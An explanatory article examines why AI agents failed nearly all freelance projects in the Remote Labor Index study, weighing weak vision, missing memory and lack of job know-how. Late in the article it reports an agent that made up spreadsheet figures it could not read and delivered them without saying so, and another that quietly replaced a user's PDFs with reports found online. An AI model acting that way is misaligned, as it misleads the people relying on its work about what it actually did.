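# Why AI agents failed freelance projects in the October 2025 study: vision, memory and job know-how

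## The October 2025 study: what the agents had to do and how they were judged

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests how much paid freelance work artificial intelligence (AI) can do without human help. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, published it in October 2025. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a desktop. The two organizations gave six agents 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed, and the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues attributed the failures to weak visual skills, missing long-term memory and an inability to learn on the job. The organizations have continued to score new agents with the index, and the best agents of 2026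 have completed several times as many projects, so we can now check that explanation against later results. How much either set of results can show depends on what the projects required and what the judges counted as success.

Most earlier tests of agents covered one kind of skill, such as fixing software bugs or finding things on websites. Doing very well on them didn't establish whether a customer would pay for an agent's work. Freelance projects come with a written order, a price and a finished product, so the researchers could ask, as Scale AI put it at the launch, whether an agent could be the freelancer and not just a useful assistant for parts of the job.

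### The projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work, and bought samples of past jobs from them for an average of $41 each. The freelancers were experienced, averaging 89 earlier jobs and 2,341 hours of work on the platform. The researchers collected 550 projects from them, added a few dozen that they had commissioned or found elsewhere online, and kept 240 after several rounds of checking and cleaning.

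Every project has three parts. The brief is the client's written description of the work and the files to be delivered. The input files are whatever the freelancer needed to start, such as photographs, measurements, a voice recording or a spreadsheet. The deliverable is the set of files the professional handed over as the finished work. The agents received the brief and the input files, and the professional's deliverable was the standard for judging theirs. Because the same professional supplied all three parts, the researchers could be fairly sure that the brief and input files contained enough information to do the job.

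The briefs vary widely in size. One is for five short animations advertising a pair of earbuds, plus 3D models of the earbuds and their case, all based on five images. Another provides a scanned floor plan, site photos and some measurements, and requires three bathroom designs with rendered views, six furniture layouts for the apartment, and then lighting, electrical, plumbing and flooring plans for the chosen layout. A third is for a browser game in which falling objects merge into bigger ones, with believable physics, music, touch controls and a total file size under 5 megabytes. One of the easier briefs is for an interactive map of the World Happiness Report's country scores, built from a single spreadsheet.

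The final collection covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Most projects are in design, video and animation, 3D modeling, audio and architecture, with fewer in data analysis, translation, web development and contract law. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, but the mean was 28.9 because a few took far longer, up to 450 hours. Prices are similarly skewed, with a median of $200, a mean of $632.60 and a maximum of $22,500. The freelancers reported these figures themselves, often in round numbers. Hours are missing for 16% of the projects and prices for 5%.

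### The agents and their instructions

The six agents were Manus, from the Chinese company of the same name; Grok 4, from xAI; Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic; GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, from OpenAI; and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from Google. Manus and ChatGPT agent are complete products with their own scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and limits. The researchers supplied scaffolds for the other four, which had the model use either a command line or a desktop that it saw through screenshots and controlled with a mouse and keyboard.

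Each agent had instructions to read the brief, create the deliverables it described, and ask no questions. The agents could not ask a client to clarify the brief or revise their work after feedback. They also received a list of the file formats that the judges' software could open, so that good work would not fail just because the judges couldn't view it.

### How the judges decided

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project. They found that a deliverable could satisfy every item on the list and still look amateurish, above all in design, so they asked for a single overall judgment instead. A trained judge read the brief, studied the professional's deliverable, opened the agent's files in a web-based viewer and took the position of a "reasonable client" who had ordered the work. The judge then gave the agent's deliverable one of three marks:

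1. It does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or is of much lower quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

Three judges marked each deliverable independently, and the majority decided the result. The automation rate, the index's main score, is the percentage of projects on which an agent earned a 2 or a 3. There is no partial credit, so an empty folder and a nearly finished game both count as failures.

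If the professional's work had a small flaw or lacked something inessential, the judges were told to forgive the same fault in the agent's work. They had up to 20 minutes for each comparison but used 11.4 on average, because they could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. They also wrote down their reasons, which the researchers later sorted by type of fault.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable verdicts than it seems, because almost every deliverable failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The judges also knew which deliverable came from an AI, and their training had included a list of typical AI faults, which might have made them quicker to reject.

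Two further checks provide better evidence. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that the judges had passed, which guards against undeserved successes. To look for undeserved failures, two of the co-authors drew an agent's deliverable from each of 50 random projects and judged it themselves. They found no case in which the judges had wrongly preferred the professional's work. With a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is more than twice the best agent's score of 2.5%. If the judges had wrongly failed one deliverable in twenty, that agent's true rate would be nearer 7.5%. So the published rates are more likely to be a little too low than too high, but a true success rate of 20% or 30% would be very hard to reconcile with the check.

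### The scores

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard for the test, has most of the rates to two decimal places, and these convert neatly into whole projects: 2.50% of 240 is 6, and 0.83% is 2. (Scale Labs describes the score as resting on only the 230 projects that it keeps private, but the published percentages fit whole numbers out of 240 and not out of 230.)

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, of 240 | Value of those projects | Elo score |
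|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $1,720 | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 | $858 | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 | $1,280 | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | $1,180 | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 | $520 | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 | $210 | 411 |

Every agent failed on nearly all of the projects. The best succeeded on six of the 240 and the worst on two, and all six agents together succeeded in 25 of 1,440 attempts. If we treat the 240 projects as a sample of similar work, the best agent's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%, and the worst agent's from about 0.1% to 3%. These ranges overlap so much that the ranking of the agents by automation rate means very little.

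The Elo score is a rating borrowed from chess. The researchers computed it largely by showing judges two agents' deliverables for the same project and asking which came closer to acceptable work. They fixed the human professionals at 1,000 and scaled the ratings so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The score can show differences between agents even on projects where both failed.

The few successes were mostly in sound and image work, report writing and code for interactive charts. Manus, for example, made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe photos and a coupon code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with a simple web visualization.

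The six projects that Manus completed made up a smaller share of the work by value than by number. They were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total of the professionals' prices. Futurism's *We Have WFH at Home* lists the top earnings as $1,810, but the study itself, Scale AI and Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* all list $1,720.

### What the index left out

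The 2.5% rate applies only to the kinds of projects in the study, so it does not estimate the share of all freelance work that AI could do in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues excluded 18 of Upwork's categories before they began collecting projects. Some of that work requires contact with the client (tutoring, customer service) or a team (project management). Other work requires a physical presence (local photography) or takes months to show results (improving a website's position in search results). The researchers also excluded desktop applications, because the judges' viewer could not run them, and most legal work, because the files contain personal information.

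The exclusion of writing matters most for interpreting the score. The researchers left out content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many such projects, so including them would have added little information. None of Upwork's four writing categories appears in the final list. Excluding them is sensible for a test meant to track progress over several years, since a project that every agent completes does not help compare them. But it also means the index starts from work on which agents were comparatively weak. The researchers applied this filter only to whole categories and did not remove individual projects from the remaining ones for having been solved by a model.

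The mix also has a smaller share of software work than the real market, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared their collection with Upwork's list of categories, not with the number of jobs in each. On the other hand, excluding client contact and teamwork probably spared the agents some tasks they would have done badly. Mazeika and colleagues note that even an agent that scored 100% might fall short of people in work the index does not cover.

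### A different result from OpenAI

A month before the RLI appeared, OpenAI published a test on which AI models did far better. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers, sales managers and software developers. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model that was not among the RLI's six, equaled or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), that the best models were already approaching the quality of experts' work.

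GPT-5 was tested on both GDPval and the RLI, so different models cannot account for the gap. Its win rate on GDPval was 39.0%, while its automation rate on the RLI was 1.7%. The experts graded GDPval carefully, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which is unsurprising when two pieces of work are close in quality.

One difference is length, though it is probably not the main reason. The median task among the 220 took a professional 5 hours, less than half the RLI's 11.5, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in 2026 that newer agents' success rate did not fall on RLI projects that took humans longer.

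The kind of work seems to matter more. The Decoder (2025) noted that PDF files, Excel files and a mixed "other" group made up over 80% of the deliverables in GDPval, whereas RLI projects more often end in a video, a 3D model or an architectural drawing. GDPval's results by occupation also suggest that the kind of work matters. According to Gizmodo, Claude Opus 4.1 equaled or beat the experts 81% of the time on the tasks of counter and rental clerks, 17% on those of film and video editors, and 2% on those of audio and video technicians. Each figure comes from only five tasks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the low ones belong to occupations whose work looks much like the RLI's, though audio editing was among the few things that the RLI's agents sometimes did as well as the professionals.

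## The explanation the researchers gave, and the theory behind it

### What the researchers said

The researchers explained the failures mostly in interviews. In Wired's *AI Agents Are Terrible Freelance Workers* (October 29, 2025), Hendrycks said that agents have trouble using different tools and finishing tasks with many steps. He said a more basic problem is that they lack long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information across sessions and use it later. They also can't do continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after training has ended. "They can't pick up skills on the job like humans," Hendrycks said, in remarks that Futurism reprinted.

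Jason Hausenloy, a co-author from the Center for AI Safety, gave the Washington Post a similar account in January 2026. He called many of the failures "kind of prosaic" and traced many of them to two limitations. Agents lack long-term memory, so they can't learn from earlier mistakes or remember feedback over days and weeks. They also struggle with visual understanding, for example in graphic design or in working out how an object would look when rotated. Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find* repeated both causes.

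Bing Liu, Scale AI's director of research and another co-author, told Tech Brew in November 2025 that agents still struggled with complex tool use, ambiguous briefs and long-running tasks. Liu was describing kinds of work that agents do badly, while Hendrycks and Hausenloy mainly named abilities that agents lack. Both accounts could be true. A brief might seem ambiguous to an agent because the agent lacks knowledge of what clients in that trade usually want. But even an agent with excellent sight and memory could go wrong on an ambiguous brief, especially since the RLI's instructions forbade questions.

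Two of the three causes, memory and job know-how, also overlap. Job know-how is the working knowledge of a trade or an employer that people pick up by doing the job and being corrected. Hendrycks tied learning on the job to memory, reasonably, since an agent that forgets each job when it ends can't get better at a trade by practicing it. But an AI model can also get know-how from its training data, where it may have learned how architects label a floor plan. An agent can therefore have some know-how without any long-term memory, and it could still lack know-how on its first day even if its memory were perfect.

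### The ten abilities

The explanation draws on *A Definition of AGI*, which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published earlier in October 2025. The paper presents a framework for measuring how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI with the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. Four of the paper's 33 authors, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, also worked on the RLI.

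They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a leading account of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by giving many people a wide range of tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and adapted human tests to measure them in AI models. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

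| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
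| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, of 100** | | **27** | **57** |

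The framework consists of task descriptions with sample questions and, for some tasks, an existing benchmark with a pass mark. People judge by hand whether a model can do each task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5 a total of 58%, one point more than the paper did. A one-point difference hardly matters for the total, but the explanation of the freelance failures depends on two scores, the 4 for vision and the 0 for memory.

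### How GPT-5 got 4 for vision and 0 for memory

Visual processing has four parts. GPT-5 earned 2 of 4 points for perception, 2 of 3 for generating images and video, 0 of 2 for visual reasoning, and 0 of 1 for scanning a complicated scene quickly and accurately. It also earned only 1 of 4 points for visual working memory, which the framework counts separately. This covers tasks such as remembering a set of pictures, editing an image step by step and keeping track of its position in a room.

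Perception includes recognizing objects, writing captions, noticing what is odd or missing in a picture, describing short clips and spotting physically impossible events in a video. A model gets 2 points for being proficient at one of these tasks and all 4 only for being proficient at every one. Visual reasoning includes rotating shapes mentally, folding flat patterns into cubes and reading charts, and a model gets the 2 points only if it is proficient at all of the tasks. GPT-5's zero therefore means that it was not proficient at all of them, though it may have been good at some. Even so, rotating and folding shapes is close to what an agent must do in the RLI's architecture and 3D modeling projects, so a weakness there is a plausible cause of failure.

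To test memory storage, graders give the model information in one session and ask about it in a new one, with external tools switched off. In most of the examples, the model has 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience between the two sessions. It may have to recall a phone number, the plot of a 3,000-word story or the hobbies of several invented people. In one example, the graders teach it a named procedure for cleaning up a dataset and ask it to apply it a week later. In another, they check whether it still signs off a user's emails the way the user asked. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part of the test.

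The last two examples are very close to picking up skills at work, so the framework counts learning on the job as part of long-term memory storage. However, Hendrycks and colleagues write that they measure cognitive abilities, not specialized know-how with economic value, and they warn that the score does not directly predict automation. A low score for an ability therefore doesn't establish that its absence caused any particular freelance project to fail. We also can't check whether agents with better vision scores completed more projects, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored only one of the six RLI agents, GPT-5.

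### Objections to the scoring

A critic on the forum LessWrong attacked the memory score in *a bad definition of agi* (October 30, 2025), arguing that GPT-5's zero is no surprise if the graders switch off external tools. The critic also found the line between an ability and a workaround arbitrary. The graders treat looking things up in a database as a workaround but let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, even though this uses strong writing to make up for weak logic. An AI made of several separable parts might think as well as a person and still fail the test because the graders had disabled one of them.

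The paper contains a partial answer. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses that reappear in harder work. One example is using a very large context window (the text and images a model can take into account at one time) to make up for missing memory. They say this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Searching a store of documents can retrieve facts, but in their view it does not replace learning from experience. They don't offer a general rule for separating workarounds from abilities, so the complaint about written reasoning still applies.

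For the definition of AGI, I think there is a fair case for testing the model without its tools.

Measuring what a model can do by itself requires testing it without tools that could do the work for it. The case for testing this way is weaker when the goal is to explain why agents failed at freelance projects. The RLI's agents had tools and could save and reopen files, so GPT-5's score of zero without tools is little evidence of what an agent could keep track of during a project.

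Another objection is that the framework applies a human theory to machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival definitions of AGI, credits the framework with fixing its ten categories in advance, so that nobody can drop a category after seeing a model do badly on it. But the audit distinguishes the origin of the human theory from the later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight the results. The evidence for the theory comes from people, and abilities that rise and fall together in people may not do so in AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, noting that reasoning tests strongly predict people's performance on other mental tasks but may not predict AI's. They gave the ten abilities equal weight because they didn't know which matter most. They also recommend looking at the separate scores, since a model with a total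 of 90% and no long-term memory would still be severely limited.

The audit also notes that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. These gaps matter a lot for freelance work, because a model might correctly identify what is wrong with a picture when asked, yet never check for mistakes while making one.

### What the study itself claims

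The RLI study has only one short paragraph on missing abilities, under the heading "Cognitive skills analysis." Mazeika and colleagues write that many of the failures stem from deficits in the kinds of abilities the AGI framework lists. For example, they write, agents often could not check their own work and fix the mistakes, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at the result, listening to it or trying it out. They add that the successes came largely in projects where the difficulty was processing text or creating images.

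This is narrower than what Hendrycks and Hausenloy told reporters. The paragraph mentions memory only as one of the framework's categories and does not attribute any type of failure to missing long-term memory or an inability to learn on the job. The study's own analysis therefore offers some support for weak visual skills as a cause, and almost none for the other two.

Even the support for vision is indirect, because checking one's work takes more than sight. To check a browser game, an agent has to decide to test it, open it, play it, notice that something is wrong and know how to repair it. An agent that sees well could still fail at any of the other steps. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2026 that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely check it critically. It got better results by adding a second agent to criticize each deliverable and send it back for revision,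 although it gave no figure for the improvement. If a critic can find faults that the first agent missed, the first agent may have been able to see some of them but failed to look.

### From observed faults to missing abilities

The researchers directly observed faults in files. They grouped the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into types such as corrupted files, incomplete work and poor quality. The judges could describe what was wrong with a deliverable, but they could not tell what had caused it. The desktop scaffold recorded each agent's actions, which might have helped to identify the causes, but the published analysis of failures relies on the judges' reasons instead.

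A floor plan that doesn't match the client's sketch, one of the faults that Mazeika and colleagues describe, can have several causes. The agent may have misread the sketch, or read it correctly and then made a mistake in the code that drew the walls. It may have lost track of a measurement halfway through, or finished a bad drawing and never opened it to check. Only some of these mistakes involve vision, but the judge would see the same wrong plan in every case.

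Removing one weakness at a time could separate the possibilities, but the researchers didn't run that experiment. The closest they came was testing GPT-5 with two scaffolds. It completed 1.7% of the projects from a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop through screenshots. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that models could not yet make full use of a graphical desktop. But the gap was only four projects against two, which could easily be chance. The scaffolds also had different tools, and the command-line version included generators for images, speech and video, so even a larger gap would not have shown whether poor vision was to blame.

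### What would support each cause

The case that weak vision caused the failures would be stronger if they were concentrated in projects where the agent had to interpret images or check a visual result, and if other differences between projects didn't explain the pattern. A direct test would give the agent an accurate written description of the images in the brief. If it then succeeded on projects it had failed before, misreading the images was probably the obstacle. To test whether agents overlook their own visual mistakes, a person could list the visible faults in a draft without explaining how to fix them. If the agent then repaired the draft, it had the skill to fix the faults but hadn't noticed them.

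Evidence for a memory problem would have to show that the agent had the information it needed and later failed to use it. If the action records showed an agent reading a measurement correctly and using a different one an hour later, that would point to trouble keeping track of information within a project, which is different from lacking long-term memory. To test long-term memory, researchers would need a series of related projects, perhaps from the same client. They could let one group of agents keep what it had learned and make another start fresh each time. If the first group improved more, that would show that long-term memory helps in this kind of work. The RLI's 240 projects are separate jobs, so its scores can't measure this directly.

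A failure would suggest a lack of job know-how if the agent understood the brief, had working tools and could see its output, but broke a convention that any experienced professional would follow. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a written guide to the trade's conventions, without the solution to the project, and checking whether its work became acceptable. If it did, that would show that the agent had lacked the knowledge, but not that it was unable to learn on the job, because the guide would have supplied what it needed to know. To show that it was unable to learn, researchers would have to correct the agent on one project and find that it repeated the mistake on the next, when a person given the same corrections would not.

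## What was wrong with the failed deliverables

Mazeika and colleagues grouped similar complaints in the written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four types of fault. They assigned each deliverable to at least one type.

| Type of fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes; robotic voice-overs; web games that work but look amateurish |
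| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes; missing source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files; damaged files; the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house whose appearance changes from one 3D view to the next |

Mazeika and colleagues present these figures as shares of all AI deliverables, while Scale AI presents them as shares of the failed ones. The difference hardly matters because more than 98% of attempts failed.

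The size of the sample matters more, because three judges marked every deliverable, so 400 evaluations could cover as few as about 130 of the 1,440 attempts. Even if they covered 400 attempts, the figure for poor quality could be off by five percentage points by chance alone. The researchers also didn't break the faults down by agent or kind of work, so we can't check whether the poor quality was concentrated in visual projects.

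### What the percentages can show

The shares add up to 113.7% because a deliverable could have more than one type of fault. If every deliverable had at least one, the excess over 100% means that at most about 14% had more than one. Scale AI wrote that a single failed project often showed several of these patterns, but judges seem to have recorded this fairly rarely.

Between 40% and 53% of deliverables had no recorded fault except corrupted files or incomplete work. Those two categories add up to 53.3%, but some deliverables may have had both faults, and all the overlaps between categories come to at most 13.7 percentage points. For deliverables with only those faults, the judges' reasons are no evidence of whether the agent could draw well or see its own mistakes.

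The work in those deliverables may also have been poor, because judges could stop at the first fatal flaw. A judge who opened an empty folder had no drawing to criticize, and one who found a video cut short could reject it without watching closely. The figures for poor quality and inconsistency are therefore probably too low. Inconsistencies would be especially easy to miss, because finding them means comparing several files. But the judges were warned in training that AI work is often inconsistent across files, so they may have looked for this deliberately.

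Repairing every corrupted file would not have raised the agents' scores by 17.6 points, because many of the repaired files might have contained poor work.

In one of Scale AI's examples, an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a client's ring. It ignored the picture and submitted two new AI-generated images, which looked amateurish and showed two different rings. The Center for AI Safety later described what seems to be the same project and listed an updated 3D model among the files to deliver. If it is the same project, the work was also incomplete, although Scale AI doesn't mention that.

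The agent's worst mistake was ignoring the client's ring, which none of the four types quite covers. Another agent made a playable web game but ignored an instruction to give it a brewing theme. Such a game could be complete and free of technical faults and still not be what the client ordered. The four types cover the condition of the files better than they cover whether the agent followed the brief.

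### The tree-care video

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on a project for Skyline Tree Services. The client wanted an animated video of about 60 seconds on trimming, pruning, stump removal and tree health. It needed flat 2D drawings, bold lettering, natural colors, icons, slight character movement and smooth transitions. According to the Center for AI Safety, the only input file was a raw voice-over recording. Whoever took the job had to invent all the pictures and match them to the narration. The professional's video includes an introduction, a consultation and a part about safety.

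Mazeika and colleagues printed frames from Gemini's video advertisement for a tree company next to the professional's, but didn't include the judges' reasons for rejecting Gemini's. One of Gemini's captions reads roughly "Persionihited Care Pla," presumably meant to be "Personalized Care Plan." That error alone would make the advertisement hard for the company to publish.

A language model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro can spell "personalized," so the garbled caption probably came from a tool. The video generator in Gemini's command-line setup was Google's Veo 3. In a review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that this setup strongly encouraged agents to use the tools that came with it. An agent that used Veo was also limited by its weaknesses, including inaccurate lettering.

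Even if Veo garbled the caption, Gemini still submitted the video. It may not have checked the finished frames, or it may have detected the mistake but been unable to get a better result from Veo. It may also have checked the frames and missed the mistake, which is the only one of these explanations that involves a failure of vision.

The video's length would have caused trouble too. Clips from this version of Veo are 8 seconds long, according to Google Cloud, so a 60-second video would need at least eight of them, all in the same style and timed to the narration. An agent could instead draw the animation with code, which makes the lettering and timing easier to control but attractive characters harder to produce.

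### The earbud animations

The earbud project left less room for invention because the client already had a design. The five input images were three photographs of the earbuds from different sides and one picture each of the battery and the charging case. The clips had to show the silicone tips, the case, the left and right markings, and how the stem comes off so the owner can swap the battery. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on the clips and the 3D models.

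A 3D artist would normally build one model from the pictures and then film it with a virtual camera. The model takes a long time to build, but every clip then shows the same earbuds, with the stem coming off in the same place. However, a badly shaped model spoils all five clips.

On one project, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each produced a poor 3D model. Manus left out the required 3D model, and its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip. No agent produced acceptable work.

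Weak vision is a more plausible explanation for this failure than for the tree-care video. To build the model, an agent has to work out a solid shape from a few flat pictures, which is similar to the mental rotation that Hausenloy said agents find hard. But GPT-5 may have understood the shape and been unable to describe its curves in code.

### Where the agents succeeded

Several of the 25 acceptable deliverables came from audio jobs, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joining voice-overs to intro and outro music. Others were logos, advertisements, written reports, data collected from the web, and code for interactive charts.

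Manus's Halloween advertisements, for example, had to include the recipe photos and coupon code and announce a "Spooktacular Sale" with 20% off everything on the site. They needed playful seasonal pictures, but they didn't need to move or match a 3D model.

Scale AI concluded that agents are good at creating things from scratch from a simple prompt, but bad at complex editing and at following precise briefs with many steps. Some results don't fit this. Agents succeeded at two editing tasks, separating a voice from its accompaniment and joining a recording to music, and at making Halloween ads that had to include the client's own photos and exact wording. Gemini failed at the tree-care video, which had a short brief and required creating almost everything from scratch.

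A better explanation may be that in most of the successful projects, one tool could do the hardest part in one step. An image generator can make a logo, and existing software can separate vocals from a song. Each result was also largely self-contained. In the earbud and tree-care projects, the agent had to make many parts that fitted together, and one bad part could ruin the whole deliverable.

The successes also show that agents could sometimes do visual work well enough for a client. The agents may still have had weak vision, since an image generator can make an attractive picture without the agent examining it closely. The successes suggest that agents had more trouble controlling and checking visual work than producing it.

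Any pattern is uncertain, though, because there were so few successes. Mazeika and colleagues name the kinds of work that succeeded but don't give a success rate for each. Design, video and audio make up much of the index, so we would expect many of the successes to come from those fields even if agents were no better at them than at other work.

### Possible causes of each type of fault

Records of how agents work sometimes show what went wrong before the agent delivered anything. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and agents doing the same 16 tasks, which included data analysis, writing and design. They hired three people on Upwork for each task and tested four agents, including Manus and ChatGPT agent. The tasks were much smaller than the RLI's projects, with people charging $24.79 on average, so the results may not carry over completely.

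Corrupted and unusable files are the easiest failures to explain without assuming that agents lack a mental ability. Wang and colleagues found that agents were accustomed to formats that suit programs, such as HTML, and often failed when they had to convert their work into Word or PowerPoint files. The RLI's desktop setup may also have caused problems. The researchers told agents what to do if they couldn't find the input folder or got "Permission denied" errors when saving, which suggests that the researchers had seen or expected such errors. Agents could have caught many broken files by trying to open them. This takes a habit of checking but often doesn't require vision, because a program that can't open a file usually reports the error in words.

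The video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes was exactly as long as one clip from Veo, so the agent may have generated one clip and stopped. To fill 8 minutes, it would have had to generate 60 clips and join them. Mazeika and colleagues don't say which agent or tool made the video, so the match could be a coincidence.

The agents spent an average of $2.34 per deliverable, and none reached the $30 limit, so the budget didn't force them to stop early. Some may have run out of time, since Brand and Burnham report that the original tests had a one-hour limit. Others seem to have treated unfinished work as complete.

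A lack of job know-how is unlikely to explain leaving out a required file, because every brief listed what to deliver. An agent might have lost track of the list during a long project, but that would be a problem with working memory or attention, not with remembering earlier jobs. It could have reread the brief. Wang and colleagues saw people do this often, especially on long tasks, while agents did not. They suggest that people reread partly because they can't remember every detail, so a worker with an imperfect memory can still deliver everything on the list.

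The case for weak vision as a cause is stronger for poor quality. An agent that can't tell that its drawing looks childish has no reason to improve it. However, drawing with code could produce the same results. Wang and colleagues found that agents used code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and graphic design, where people mostly used software with a visual interface. One agent designed a web page using a basic library for drawing shapes. A person who had to draw by typing coordinates, without seeing the result, would probably also end up with circles and rectangles.

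Poor vision doesn't explain the robotic voice-overs. The command-line agents had a speech generator from OpenAI, and a voice-over made with it could sound only as natural as the generator allowed. An agent with good hearing might have noticed the problem and tried different settings, but still might not have been able to fix it. Agents may also have produced poor work because they lacked the job know-how to tell what standard a client in a particular trade expects.

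Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies especially when agents used AI generation tools. If an agent asks an image generator for the front of a house and then for the back, it may get two different houses unless it supplies the first picture with the second request. This can look like forgetting, but it can happen even when the agent remembers the first house perfectly. Building one 3D model and rendering it from both sides would avoid the problem.

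Weak vision can also cause faults that don't look visual. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't extract them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports that a user had supplied as PDFs, so it used reports it found online instead. The agent that ignored the client's ring may likewise have switched to new images because it couldn't edit the one it had.

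The agent invented figures even though it was able to read the bills, because it hadn't gone about reading them in a way that worked. When Wang and colleagues gave it a description of how people had done the task, it looked at the bills one at a time, copied out the figures and produced a correct spreadsheet.

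## Weak visual skills: misreading the input and not seeing one's own mistakes

Freelance work requires several visual skills. An agent may have to read figures off a picture of a bill, keep a house the same shape in every picture of its design, or look at a web page it has built and notice what is wrong. Hausenloy blamed weak visual understanding, which covers all of these skills. But an agent can read a drawing well and still never check its own, so each skill needs its own evidence.

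### How a model takes in a picture

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it represents as lists of numbers. A multimodal model, which accepts pictures as well as text, must convert pictures into the same form. Usually, software shrinks the picture if it is too large and cuts it into a grid of small squares called patches. A neural network then turns each patch, or small group of patches, into a list of numbers that represents its colors, edges and shapes. These lists are the picture's tokens. The model processes them together with the tokens of the brief, and whatever it writes about the picture depends on what the picture's tokens contain.

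With patches 16 pixels wide, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches. Larger pictures take more computation, so developers usually set a size limit, which matters a lot for technical drawings. An A3 floor plan scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 4,960 pixels long. If the software shrinks it to 1,024 pixels, a wall line half a millimeter thick goes from six pixels wide to just over one, and a measurement written 2.5 millimeters high goes from 30 pixels to six. Reasoning can't recover digits that the shrinking has blurred. An agent can avoid this by cropping the original file and enlarging one room at a time, but it has to realize that it needs to.

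Resolution is only part of the problem. To specify where a wall ends, the model has to write out coordinates, which it estimates from the tokens rather than measures. Its training may not have prepared it well for this, because much of the training data for multimodal models pairs pictures with captions, and a caption is more likely to mention that an apartment has a kitchen than to contain the exact length of the kitchen's left wall.

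### How an agent draws

An agent usually makes visual work by writing code. For a floor plan, the code lists the end points of every wall, and a drawing program turns the list into lines. The agent can reread its code, but it can't see the finished picture until it opens the file or takes a screenshot. A careful agent therefore runs the code, looks at the picture, changes the code to fix what is wrong, and repeats.

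With computer use, the agent works in a graphical program instead. It gets a screenshot, gives a click position or text to type, and gets another screenshot. It has to read the screen at every step, and it has trouble with small targets. *VISUALSKILL* (2026), which compares text-only guides for using computer programs with guides that include screenshots, found the screenshots most useful for controls that are hard to describe in words, such as toolbar icons and color swatches. Agents with a text-only guide often clicked the wrong part of a larger element, such as a text field when they needed the arrow beside it. The screenshots made little difference for short sequences of clearly specified actions.

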